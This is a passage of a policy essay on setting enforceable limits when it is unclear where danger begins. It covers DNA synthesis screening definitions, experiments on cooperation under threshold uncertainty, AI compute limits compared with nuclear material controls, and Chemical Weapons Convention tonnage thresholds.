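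Suppose an order would earn a provider $100, but filling it wrongly could bring a fine of $1 million. The order is not worth filling if the chance of a fine exceeds 1 in 10,000. A provider that can't estimate that chance would do best to refuse every doubtful order, including many for legitimate research. Without fines, it would do best to fill them all. Changing the size of the fine would not help the provider tell dangerous orders from harmless ones.

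Providers already face some of this legal risk, because more than 50 countries restrict exports of certain DNA and shipping the wrong sequence abroad can break those rules. The industry has asked for clearer instructions for two decades. In 2006, a US advisory board recommended that the government clarify which genetic elements its export controls covered, and in 2019 the leaders of Twist Bioscience, a large provider, called for a detailed catalogue of harmful sequences and how they work. When Beal and Alexanian wrote, they knew of no effort within the American, British or EU governments to build one.

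One proposal is for a standard that sorts sequences into three categories: those everyone agrees are harmless, those everyone agrees are potentially dangerous, and a grey area of disputed and poorly understood ones. Regulators would test and penalise providers only on the first two categories. A provider would fail if it shipped a sequence from the second category without checking the customer, but it could treat a grey-area sequence as either harmless or dangerous.

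Such a standard has two boundaries, with a grey area for disputed sequences between them. Officials could start enforcing the clear cases without waiting for scientists to resolve the others. The grey area would also give providers time to update their software. If researchers found that a supposedly harmless gene helped to produce a toxin, the standard could list it as disputed at first and as dangerous later.

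An examiner can use an imperfect definition to test providers on clear cases, but a provider deciding on a doubtful order needs a better one. This difference reconciles two opposing views of the existing definitions. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC, 2025) considers the 2023 and 2024 definitions sufficient for measuring a provider's basic screening ability, while *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* calls current definitions unclear and says they leave a lot to interpretation.

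Beal and Alexanian are less convincing when they say the grey area's actual risks "are not expected to be particularly high". That is plausible for genes so poorly understood that hardly anyone could misuse them deliberately, but harder to accept for disputed sequences, each of which at least one expert team's software has flagged. The size of the grey area matters most for sequences from controlled agents, and it contains about 47% of those in the later study.

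Beal and Alexanian also want the industry to lead the work. They argue that security officials find it easier to call a sequence dangerous than to declare it safe, while companies have a commercial reason to identify the harmless ones. But companies have the same reason to call too many sequences harmless, and Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over its own rules, among the risks of screening policy. Beal and Alexanian disclose that they lead the consortium that would write the standard.

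The November policy helps with that problem by giving NIST the final decision. NIST could still use the consortium's work, which would save it years. If NIST adopts a simple list of what to flag, providers will have a definite answer for every order, but NIST will have to decide whether to flag genes that nobody yet understands.

### Genes of unknown function

Lists of organisms are a crude guide to danger. Even in a very dangerous bacterium, most genes serve basic survival and have little or nothing to do with disease. A harmful gene may also occur in an unlisted organism. Godbold, Hewitt and colleagues (2023), in *Improved understanding of biorisk for research involving microbial modification*, therefore argued for adding sequences of concern (SOCs) to rules that had relied on lists of organisms.

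A sequence's function is a better guide to its danger, but only if someone knows the function. *Annotation of Functions of Sequences of Concern* describes a database of how sequences contribute to disease, such as by damaging the host directly or by helping a microbe evade the immune system. Each entry is based on at least one publication. For most entries, the evidence comes from the microbe in which the gene naturally occurs. Researchers had shown the same effect in a different microbe for only about 100 entries.

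In *Innocent Until Proven Guilty*, Godbold, Ternus and colleagues (2025) propose a strict test for all non-viral sequences. A sequence should count as a sequence of concern (SOC) only if its best match has a harmful function demonstrated in the published literature. A gene of unknown function would pass, even if it came from a regulated bacterium. They point out that screening is costly for providers, and that a gene with no known function cannot, by definition, resemble one with a known harmful function.

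The IAEA applies the opposite standard of proof to plutonium, counting an amount as significant if the possibility of making a weapon from it "cannot be excluded". One reason to treat genes differently is that someone who wants to cause harm has to know which gene to order, and a gene that specialists are unsure about is a poor choice. Plutonium's use in weapons is already well known. Alexanian and colleagues make a similar argument about the undecided sequences in their collection.

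The burden of flagging every unexplained gene also supports Godbold and colleagues' position. If one in 10,000 such genes were dangerous, flagging all of them would make sense only if missing the dangerous one were at least 9,999 times as bad as investigating a harmless order. A potential catastrophe might be that bad, but the chance that a customer both wants to cause harm and knows what the gene does, when no published research explains it, must be much lower than one in 10,000.

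But a lack of published evidence may only mean that nobody has done the experiment. A strict test would also always be somewhat out of date, because it would rely on past demonstrations. *ADAPT*, which describes a programme for detecting new biological threats, says governments need an unambiguous definition of SOCs before they can enforce rules that go beyond lists of organisms. That definition would take account of a sequence's function, the organism it comes from and its potential use as a weapon. HHS has encouraged software that predicts what an unfamiliar sequence would do, so that screening does not depend entirely on known examples. AI tools that can redesign harmful sequences strengthen the case for such software.

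Prediction can raise false alarms, and the National Academies had good reason to doubt it in 2010. If it becomes reliable, a regulator could use it to choose which unexplained sequences a person should review, while still requiring published evidence before penalising a provider that shipped one.

The two sides are closer than the slogan "innocent until proven guilty" suggests. Both want to judge bacterial genes by what they do, and Godbold and colleagues accept that the source organism will remain critical for judging viral sequences. A virus has few genes, and a fragment of its genome may matter mainly as part of the whole. The UK's 2024 guidance combines the two tests by requiring a sequence of concern both to contribute to disease or toxicity and to be the best match to a regulated agent. For bacteria, Godbold and colleagues' test seems the better basis for penalties because a provider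 can look up whether a harmful function has been published, but it is a weaker basis for deciding what to research next.

### Why parts of the list are secret

The IAEA's 8 kg threshold is public, although some of the reasoning behind it probably remains secret. For DNA, by contrast, the general criteria and the lists of regulated organisms are public, but the developers of the most detailed sequence collections restrict access to them.

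A complete collection of harmful sequences would itself be useful to an attacker, because it would bring together knowledge now scattered across thousands of publications, whereas knowing the 8 kg figure does not help anyone obtain plutonium. HHS warns that such a collection would be a biosecurity risk if it reached the wrong people, and advises anyone who builds one to encrypt it, control access and vet the staff. Manufacturers of benchtop synthesizers should not store an unencrypted copy on the machine if it includes sequences from unregulated organisms.

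Alexanian and colleagues likewise license their test collection only to qualified organisations. SecureDNA, a free screening system that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compares each customer's order with its database while both are encrypted. This keeps the customer's designs confidential and prevents users from extracting a catalogue of dangerous sequences.

Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. Outside scientists can recalculate what an inspection based on 8 kg would detect, but they can't go through a restricted collection and object to individual entries. Blind tests are a partial remedy. Since October 2025, SecureDNA and IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation in Geneva, have let providers screen a set of unlabelled sequences and receive a pass or a fail. The result shows whether a provider's screening matches the expected answers, but not whether those answers are correct.

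HHS asks customers to tell the provider in advance if they know that an order contains an SOC, and to include evidence of a legitimate purpose. A specialist working on a regulated virus can easily do that, but a researcher who borrows a little-known bacterial gene may have no way of knowing that it is on a restricted list until the provider asks about it. NIST will have to decide how much of its own list to show to suppliers, customers and outside scientists.

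## How an uncertain danger threshold affects agreement and enforcement

A government that accepts a limit on a dangerous input wants other governments to accept and keep to it too. Getting them to do so is easier when everyone knows where the danger starts. If the threshold is uncertain, negotiators can still write an exact number into a treaty, but they need another reason for people to respect it.

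### Conspicuous lines, rules and standards

Adversaries sometimes settle on limits that no court could impose. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) marvelled that nobody had exploded a nuclear weapon in war for sixty years, and attributed this partly to a convention that nuclear weapons are different. By the end of the 1950s, engineers could build nuclear weapons less powerful than the largest conventional bombs, and some military planners thought the convention should not apply to these smaller weapons. It applied to them anyway, so the line between nuclear and conventional weapons does not mark a jump in destructive power.

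An older passage by Schelling, reprinted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, explains that a line such as "no nuclear weapons" can hold because both sides understand it without discussion. If the limit were ten weapons, someone could ask why not eleven, and if only military targets were allowed, the sides would argue about how close to a village a target may be. Once one side has made an exception for a single bridge, the case for the next target seems almost as strong.

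Thresholds in kilograms or FLOP mark differences of degree, so they lack this advantage. A developer can always ask why 10^25 operations are acceptable and 1.1 × 10^25 are not. A round number is still easier to agree on than the numbers near it, and a number can become conspicuous through long use, as the IAEA's 8 kg has.

A law can also omit a numerical threshold. A rule states in advance what people may do, such as training a model with up to 10^26 operations. A standard, such as a ban on unreasonably dangerous models, leaves a regulator or court to decide later what it means in a particular case. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) explains that rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret and apply.

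A rule is cheaper than a standard when the same decision comes up often. Suppose a rule costs $10 million to write and $10 to apply to each case, while a standard costs $1 million to write and $1,000 to apply. The rule becomes cheaper after about 9,100 cases. A DNA provider with 100,000 orders a year would reach that number in about five weeks, but a regulator examining 25 AI models a year would need more than 360 years. On cost alone, case-by-case judgement is enough for AI. Gene synthesis needs a rule, though a rule for dangerous DNA is very hard to write.

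Standards have another drawback when the regulated companies are large. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, consider a regulator that watches how companies behave before it sets the requirement, so that it can learn what compliance costs them and choose a more suitable level. But a company that is large relative to the market will change its behaviour to influence the requirement, which it cannot do once the regulator has fixed a rule. Only a few companies train the most advanced AI models, so this drawback is fairly serious when regulating them.

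### Why a known threshold helps

Environmental treaties often fail because each country would rather let the others bear the cost. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett (2012) considered a catastrophe that occurs if total emissions cuts fall short of a known amount. If the loss from the catastrophe is much larger than the cost of avoiding it, no country wants its own shortfall to trigger it. The countries then only need to agree on how much each will cut, and in Barrett's words "nature herself enforces" the agreement. If the loss is not much larger than the cost, a known threshold helps much less.

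Barrett illustrates this with an earlier experiment in which six players had €40 each. Together they had to pay in €120, or face a 90% chance of losing whatever they had left. Under a treaty, each would pay €20 and keep €20. If one player withdrew, the other five would do best to pay €84 between them and leave the sixth to cover the remaining €36. Paying would leave him with €4, and refusing would give him a 10% chance of keeping his €40, which is also worth €4 on average. Withdrawing would therefore reduce his expected payoff from €20 to €4.

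Uncertainty about the threshold removes an incentive for restraint that players have when the threshold is known. Suppose each of ten players loses 15 if the group shows too little restraint, and gives up 1 for each unit of restraint they provide. If the threshold is known to be 150 units and the group has provided 149, any player who provides the last unit gives up 1 to avoid losing 15.

If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of 100 units, each unit has a 1 in 100 chance of being the deciding one. A unit costs a player 1 and is worth 0.15 to that player and 1.5 to all ten players together. Each player therefore wants the others to pay but would lose by paying. If the range is *R* units wide, each unit is worth 15/*R* to the player who buys it, so a self-interested player has a reason to pay only if the range is no wider than 15 units.

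Uncertainty about the size of the loss does not have this effect. If the loss could be anything from 10 to 20, the unit of restraint that keeps the players from crossing a known threshold is still worth 15 on average. But a known threshold does not guarantee success. One player's restraint achieves nothing if the others do nothing, so the players have to be able to talk and trust one another's promises.

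### What happened in the laboratory

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested the effect of an uncertain threshold with 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, who played in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip earned each member of the group €0.05, but each member lost €15 if the group bought fewer chips than the threshold. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

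When the threshold was known to be 150 chips, eight of the ten groups avoided the loss. When only the size of the loss was uncertain, between €10 and €20, all ten groups avoided it. When the threshold was somewhere between 100 and 200 chips, nine groups were certain to suffer the loss and one had a 7% chance of avoiding it. When both the threshold and the loss were uncertain, three groups had a chance of avoiding the loss, which was at most 20%. A computerised spinning wheel then chose the thresholds, and all four groups that had a chance of avoiding the loss suffered it.

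The extra €0.05 per chip raises the range at which buying stops being worthwhile from 15 to 15.8 chips (15/0.95). Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested ranges on both sides of this value. They recruited 300 more students and compared them with two of the 2012 sets of groups.

| Threshold, in chips | Value of a €1 chip to its buyer | Average bought by a group | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledge |
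|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 if it decides the outcome | 150.9 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 153.5 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 117.4 | None | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 112.9 | None | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 77.2 | None | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 condition had at least a 30% chance of escaping. In the 140–160 condition, no group bought more than 139 chips, one short of the lowest possible threshold.

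The payoffs explain the broken promises. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each player would finish with €10 if all ten bought 20 chips, not counting a fixed €20 for taking part. A player who bought only the ten cheap chips while the other nine bought 20 could expect €18. With a known threshold of 150, the same choice would reduce a player's payoff from €12.50 to €2.25.

Behaviour changed strikingly between a range of 10 chips and one of 20, but the evidence comes from ten groups for each range. The theory predicted that players facing a wide range would buy nothing, but the groups bought 77 chips on average, and buying the cheap ones helped everyone.

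Later work found a milder effect in a longer game. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), 40 groups of six played ten rounds, so players could see whether others were doing what they had promised. Ten groups knew they had to pay in $120. The other 30 knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240, and some of these learned a narrower range in round 6.

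| What the group knew | Average paid in | Groups that paid at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| $120 throughout | $119.00 | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | $101.40 | 30% |
| $84–156 from round 6 | $109.40 | 40% |
| $108–132 from round 6 | $124.20 | 70% |

The narrow warning raised contributions, but the increase from 30% to 70% of groups was not statistically significant. Only 20% of the groups that received the warning paid the $132 that would have made them safe. Groups that received no warning still paid in 85% as much as those that knew the threshold. Hurlstone and colleagues also cite evidence that people cooperate more when the threshold is uncertain than when there is none. An uncertain threshold therefore seems to reduce cooperation but not eliminate it, although groups that pay in most of what they need may still suffer the loss.

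### From students to governments

Barrett and Dannenberg did not tell the players that the game was about climate change. They argue that the results apply equally to other shared limits, such as the amount of debris in orbit or the use of antibiotics. But the players were equal, had little at stake and could not punish anyone, whereas governments in a real negotiation differ in wealth and power, deal with each other for decades and can offer or withhold trade.

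The players also knew the exact range and that every value in it was equally likely, which made cooperation easier than it is in the real world. In the 145–155 condition, they knew that 155 chips would make them safe, so they had a definite number to aim for. Nobody can name an amount of training compute that is certainly dangerous, or a larger amount that no dangerous capability could require.

A more serious difference is that the experiments added the players' contributions together. This suits emissions, because the atmosphere mixes everyone's gases, but it suits weapons less. If nine states guard their plutonium well and a tenth diverts some, the nine states' care does not offset the diversion. Similarly, one DNA provider that ships a dangerous order can undo the restraint of all the others. An agreement on such inputs needs nearly everyone to take part, and the experiments did not measure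 how uncertainty affects such broad participation.

The reasoning about small steps carries over better. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears at an unknown point between 10^25 and 10^28 FLOP, and is equally likely to appear in each of the three tenfold intervals. A developer who increases training compute from 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has about a 1.4% chance of crossing that point. About 24 such 10% increases lead to 10^26 FLOP and together carry a one in three chance. Each increase looks almost harmless, and the developer gets most of the benefit while everyone shares the danger.

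### Agreeing on a number

When danger might begin anywhere in a wide range, there is little reason to choose one limit over another close to it. Governments accepted a limit of 2°C of warming at Copenhagen in 2009, but a year later in Cancun they were already discussing 1.5°C, as Hurlstone and colleagues note.

Countries may also suspect that a rival chose the threshold to suit itself. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) reports that France's AI Commission claimed the 2023 US order reinforced American dominance by slowing AI development abroad. A government could more easily answer such a charge if it could show where danger began.

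Governments were slow to agree on controls for nuclear material even though the physics was well understood. Bernabei and colleagues count seven years from the first American proposals for international control in 1946 to the speech by President Eisenhower that started serious talks. Governments then took three years to negotiate the IAEA's statute and another to bring it into force. They had agreed to safeguard nuclear material about two decades before the agency's experts supplied their estimates of a significant quantity in 1977.

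### Proving a violation

An exact limit lets an inspector prove a violation without having to prove that it was dangerous. Partly for this reason, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) prefer limits on compute to capability tests in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which proposes that governments be able to halt very large training runs. They also argue that tests for known dangers can miss unknown ones. Their proposal includes limits built into chips, a register of where chips go, and controls on production and export. Each needs a definite threshold, because an inspector can't report a breach of an unstated limit.

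The inspector still needs evidence, but Sastry and colleagues warn that a visit to count a company's chips might reveal other secrets. They also warn that current methods of monitoring what the chips are doing are probably too intrusive for use between states. Bernabei and colleagues suggest that software on the chips could record only a few facts, such as whether a training run had passed a compute threshold, and not the training data.

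They expect companies to resist even that, and cite Apple's 2016 legal fight over the FBI's demand for access to a suspect's iPhone. This difficulty comes from the secrecy of the computing, so knowing exactly where danger begins would not remove it.

### Penalising a violation

Governments may agree that a state has exceeded a limit and still be reluctant to punish it. The state can say that going 5% over the limit did no harm, and if the danger threshold could lie anywhere in a wide range, it is probably right. Punishment would certainly hurt the state, and would hurt its neighbours too if they restricted trade, but would prevent only a small increase in risk.

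The poker-chip game gives a rough idea of how large a penalty has to be. When the threshold could be anywhere from 145 to 155, players needed no fine, because an expensive chip was worth more than it cost. With a range of 140 to 160, a fine of €0.20 for each missing chip would have made up the difference, and with a range of 100 to 200, the fine would have had to be €0.80. A more uncertain threshold requires a larger penalty, but it also makes any penalty harder to justify.

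Barrett and Dannenberg therefore recommend that treaties rely on incentives other than fear of crossing the threshold. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries that stay outside it. A country that would lose more from those restrictions than it gains by staying out will want to join once enough others have. Another treaty reduced oil spills by setting technical standards for tankers, and countries had more reason to adopt the standards as more of the others did.

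Requiring certification for access to a large market could work even when an input's danger is uncertain. A DNA provider that needs the certification to sell there has a reason to screen its orders, whatever it thinks of the danger. But without a clear list of what to screen for, heavy fines push providers to refuse doubtful orders from legitimate laboratories.

### The burden on legitimate users

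In the game, a group that knew the threshold was 150 could stay safe by buying 150 chips. When the group knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200, it had to buy 200 chips to be sure of staying safe, even though the average threshold was still 150. This raised each player's cost from €6 to €11.

When a limit applies to an input, much of this extra burden falls on people who use the input harmlessly. Sastry and colleagues would reduce this burden by exempting small-scale computing and by using compute controls only for risks serious enough to justify acting in advance. This would protect most users, but not developers of harmless large models.

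### Revising the line

Better evidence about a danger is a reason to change the threshold, but changing it means renegotiating the agreement. Parties that benefit from the current threshold have an interest in disputing the evidence. A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date as training methods improve, even without new evidence about the danger.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel regularly review the compute limit, as does the JRC study. When a model matched the previous best performance on a broad set of tests with less compute, the panel could lower the limit. If the model needed half as much compute, for example, the panel might halve the limit. This method would track general efficiency well, but it could miss a model that was dangerous in one field and mediocre in others.

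Scientists could learn a great deal about where a danger lies without making it any easier for governments to cooperate. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, narrowing the range of possible thresholds from 100 chips to 20 raised contributions by half but left every group below the threshold. The smaller reduction from 20 to 10 enabled four groups to avoid the loss with certainty and gave the others a chance of avoiding it.

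### Whether sharpness explains nuclear control

Training compute has no known equivalent of critical mass. The best-known comparison of compute with uranium hardly mentions this difference, though it may seem to explain the relative success of nuclear control.

Sastry and colleagues extend their comparison of training with enrichment to the whole supply chain. Miners and mills turn uranium ore into a concentrate called yellowcake for enrichment plants, and factories turn raw materials into chips for data centres. In this comparison, a chip is like a centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium, and a data centre is like an enrichment plant. Governments track nuclear material with records, serial numbers, inspections and export controls, and they could try to track chips similarly.

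Chips may even be easier to control at the source, because some steps in making them depend on a single company. By comparison, Sastry and colleagues cite a count of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the civilian goods that nuclear exporters control because they could help make weapons.

The comparison also has weaknesses. Chips are not radioactive, so border guards can't detect them as they might detect uranium, and inspectors can't use radiation to check what they have been told. Publishing information matters more for AI because someone with moderate expertise can use a published model, whereas states that obtained weapon designs have often still failed to build a weapon because they lacked the material or the skill.

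AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the nuclear model for three reasons. First, AI has many more uses than nuclear technology, which supplies less than 10% of the world's energy. Second, governments cannot withhold any input to AI as they can plutonium and enriched uranium. Smugglers have taken advanced chips to China despite export controls, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the need for such chips. Third, the value of AI rises by degrees, whereas a state either has nuclear weapons or does not, and even an old, crude one changes its position in the world.

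The point about inputs is the strongest, but it overstates the contrast. Governments have also failed to keep nuclear material from some determined states, such as North Korea, and a control that delays access for several years can still be useful. Sastry and colleagues describe compute controls as a way to influence when, rather than whether, others obtain a capability.

Only the last of the three arguments concerns sharpness, and it is about owning a weapon, not about how many kilograms it takes to make one. A clear line between having a bomb and not having one makes a nuclear test easy to condemn, but it may also make a bomb more attractive to a government that wants status. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Nuclear Weapons and Clear Lines* finds that countries win prestige from achievements they plainly have or lack, such as a space programme, a supersonic airliner or a nuclear submarine.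 Raising literacy brings less prestige because there is no point at which a country has done it.

Sharpness is also easy to confuse with other properties that make an input controllable. The table separates them.

| Property | Plutonium and enriched uranium | AI training | Synthetic DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp danger | Yes, but at a different amount for each builder | No known point | Depends on the sequence |
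| Scarcity | Hard to produce | Few makers of advanced chips | Many providers |
| Detectability | Gives off radiation | Large data centres are conspicuous, single chips are not | The maker can read the sequence |
| Amounts that add up | Yes | Within the training of one model | Only if the fragments fit together |
| Easy copying | No | Models yes, chips no | Yes, in living cells |

Natural uranium helps to separate the effect of a sharp danger threshold from the effects of a material's other properties. No amount of it will explode unless it is enriched or a reactor turns some of it into plutonium, so it has no critical mass for a bomb. Yet the IAEA tracks it and counts 10 tonnes as one significant quantity. The agency can do this because uranium is a physical material that it can weigh, follow and add up across stores.

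The IAEA has based its plutonium inspections on a threshold of 8 kg for decades, while the US government uses 4 kg for planning, so the inspection system does not depend on knowing exactly how much plutonium is dangerous.

A sharp danger threshold probably helps in two ways. Laboratories can work with a very small sample of plutonium without raising fears of a bomb, because the sample can't explode. The same isn't true of a few copies of a dangerous virus. Governments can also agree more easily on what to prevent when a weapon either exists or doesn't. Scarcity and detectability seem to matter more for checking that governments comply. We can't tell from the history of nuclear control how much each property contributed, because fissile material has all of them.

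### Exact lines for chemicals

Poisons have no critical mass, so the Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful test of whether inspectors can enforce exact limits when danger doesn't rise suddenly at a particular quantity. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite it as one of the models for their controls on compute. The convention came into force in 1997, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries out the inspections.

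The convention bans member states from making or holding any toxic chemical for use as a weapon, in any amount. It also sets tonnage thresholds for civilian industry, which determine when a state must declare a plant and when the OPCW may inspect it. Three lists, called schedules, group chemicals by how useful they are for weapons and for industry.

| Chemical | Example | Declare a plant above, per year | Inspect a plant above, per year |
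|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, the agent BZ | BZ, which incapacitates people | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | Amiton, once a pesticide | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, ingredients for weapons | Thiodiglycol, used in inks | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used to make plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Most unlisted organic chemicals | Many industrial products | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

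Schedule 1 lists chemicals with almost no civilian use, including nerve agents such as sarin. A state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, and only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against chemical weapons.

These chemicals can kill in amounts much smaller than their thresholds, and the danger from phosgene does not change abruptly at 30 tonnes. In 1995, members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo underground with a few litres of impure sarin, far less than the tonne that a state may lawfully hold. The thresholds seem to reflect industry's use of each chemical and the number of plants the OPCW could reasonably visit, as well as how dangerous the chemical is. A plant manager can compare annual output with the threshold without judging these factors.

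The thresholds were probably easier to accept because crossing one has limited consequences. A company that makes 31 tonnes of phosgene instead of 29 has to provide information, but it can keep making it. A state that makes one tonne for a weapon breaks the convention, even though the plant is below every threshold for phosgene. The IAEA's system also separates the ban, which applies to any amount, from the number that guides inspections.

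Routine inspections have mostly gone smoothly. Before the pandemic, the OPCW made about 240 industrial inspections a year, out of roughly 5,000 sites it could visit. At that rate the average site would get a visit about once every 20 years, although inspectors go more often to sites that handle the most dangerous chemicals. Inspectors also verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons. The United States was the last declaring state to finish destroying its stockpile, in July 2023.

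The thresholds have been of little use against states that hid their weapons or used unlisted chemicals. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. They relied on evidence about the attacks, such as samples and witness interviews, rather than on a plant's annual output. Chlorine has no tonnage threshold because it is too common in industry to be on the convention's schedules, but using it as a weapon still violates the convention.

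In April 2021, four years after the attacks on Ltamenah, member states imposed a modest penalty by suspending Syria's right to vote in the OPCW. The delay arose because governments disagreed about the evidence and about whether to act against an ally of Russia. Doubt about where danger begins was not a cause, since people had already died.

The schedules have also been slow to change. In 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that the schedules did not list. In November 2019, member states agreed to amend the schedules for the first time, adding several groups of these agents, and the change took effect in June 2020. The general ban already covered Novichoks, so the gap affected what states had to declare but not what they were allowed to do.

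If a member of the convention suspects another of cheating, it can request a challenge inspection, in which the OPCW sends inspectors to any site in that state at short notice. The request does not depend on a tonnage threshold. No government had requested one by the time the last declared weapons were destroyed in 2023.
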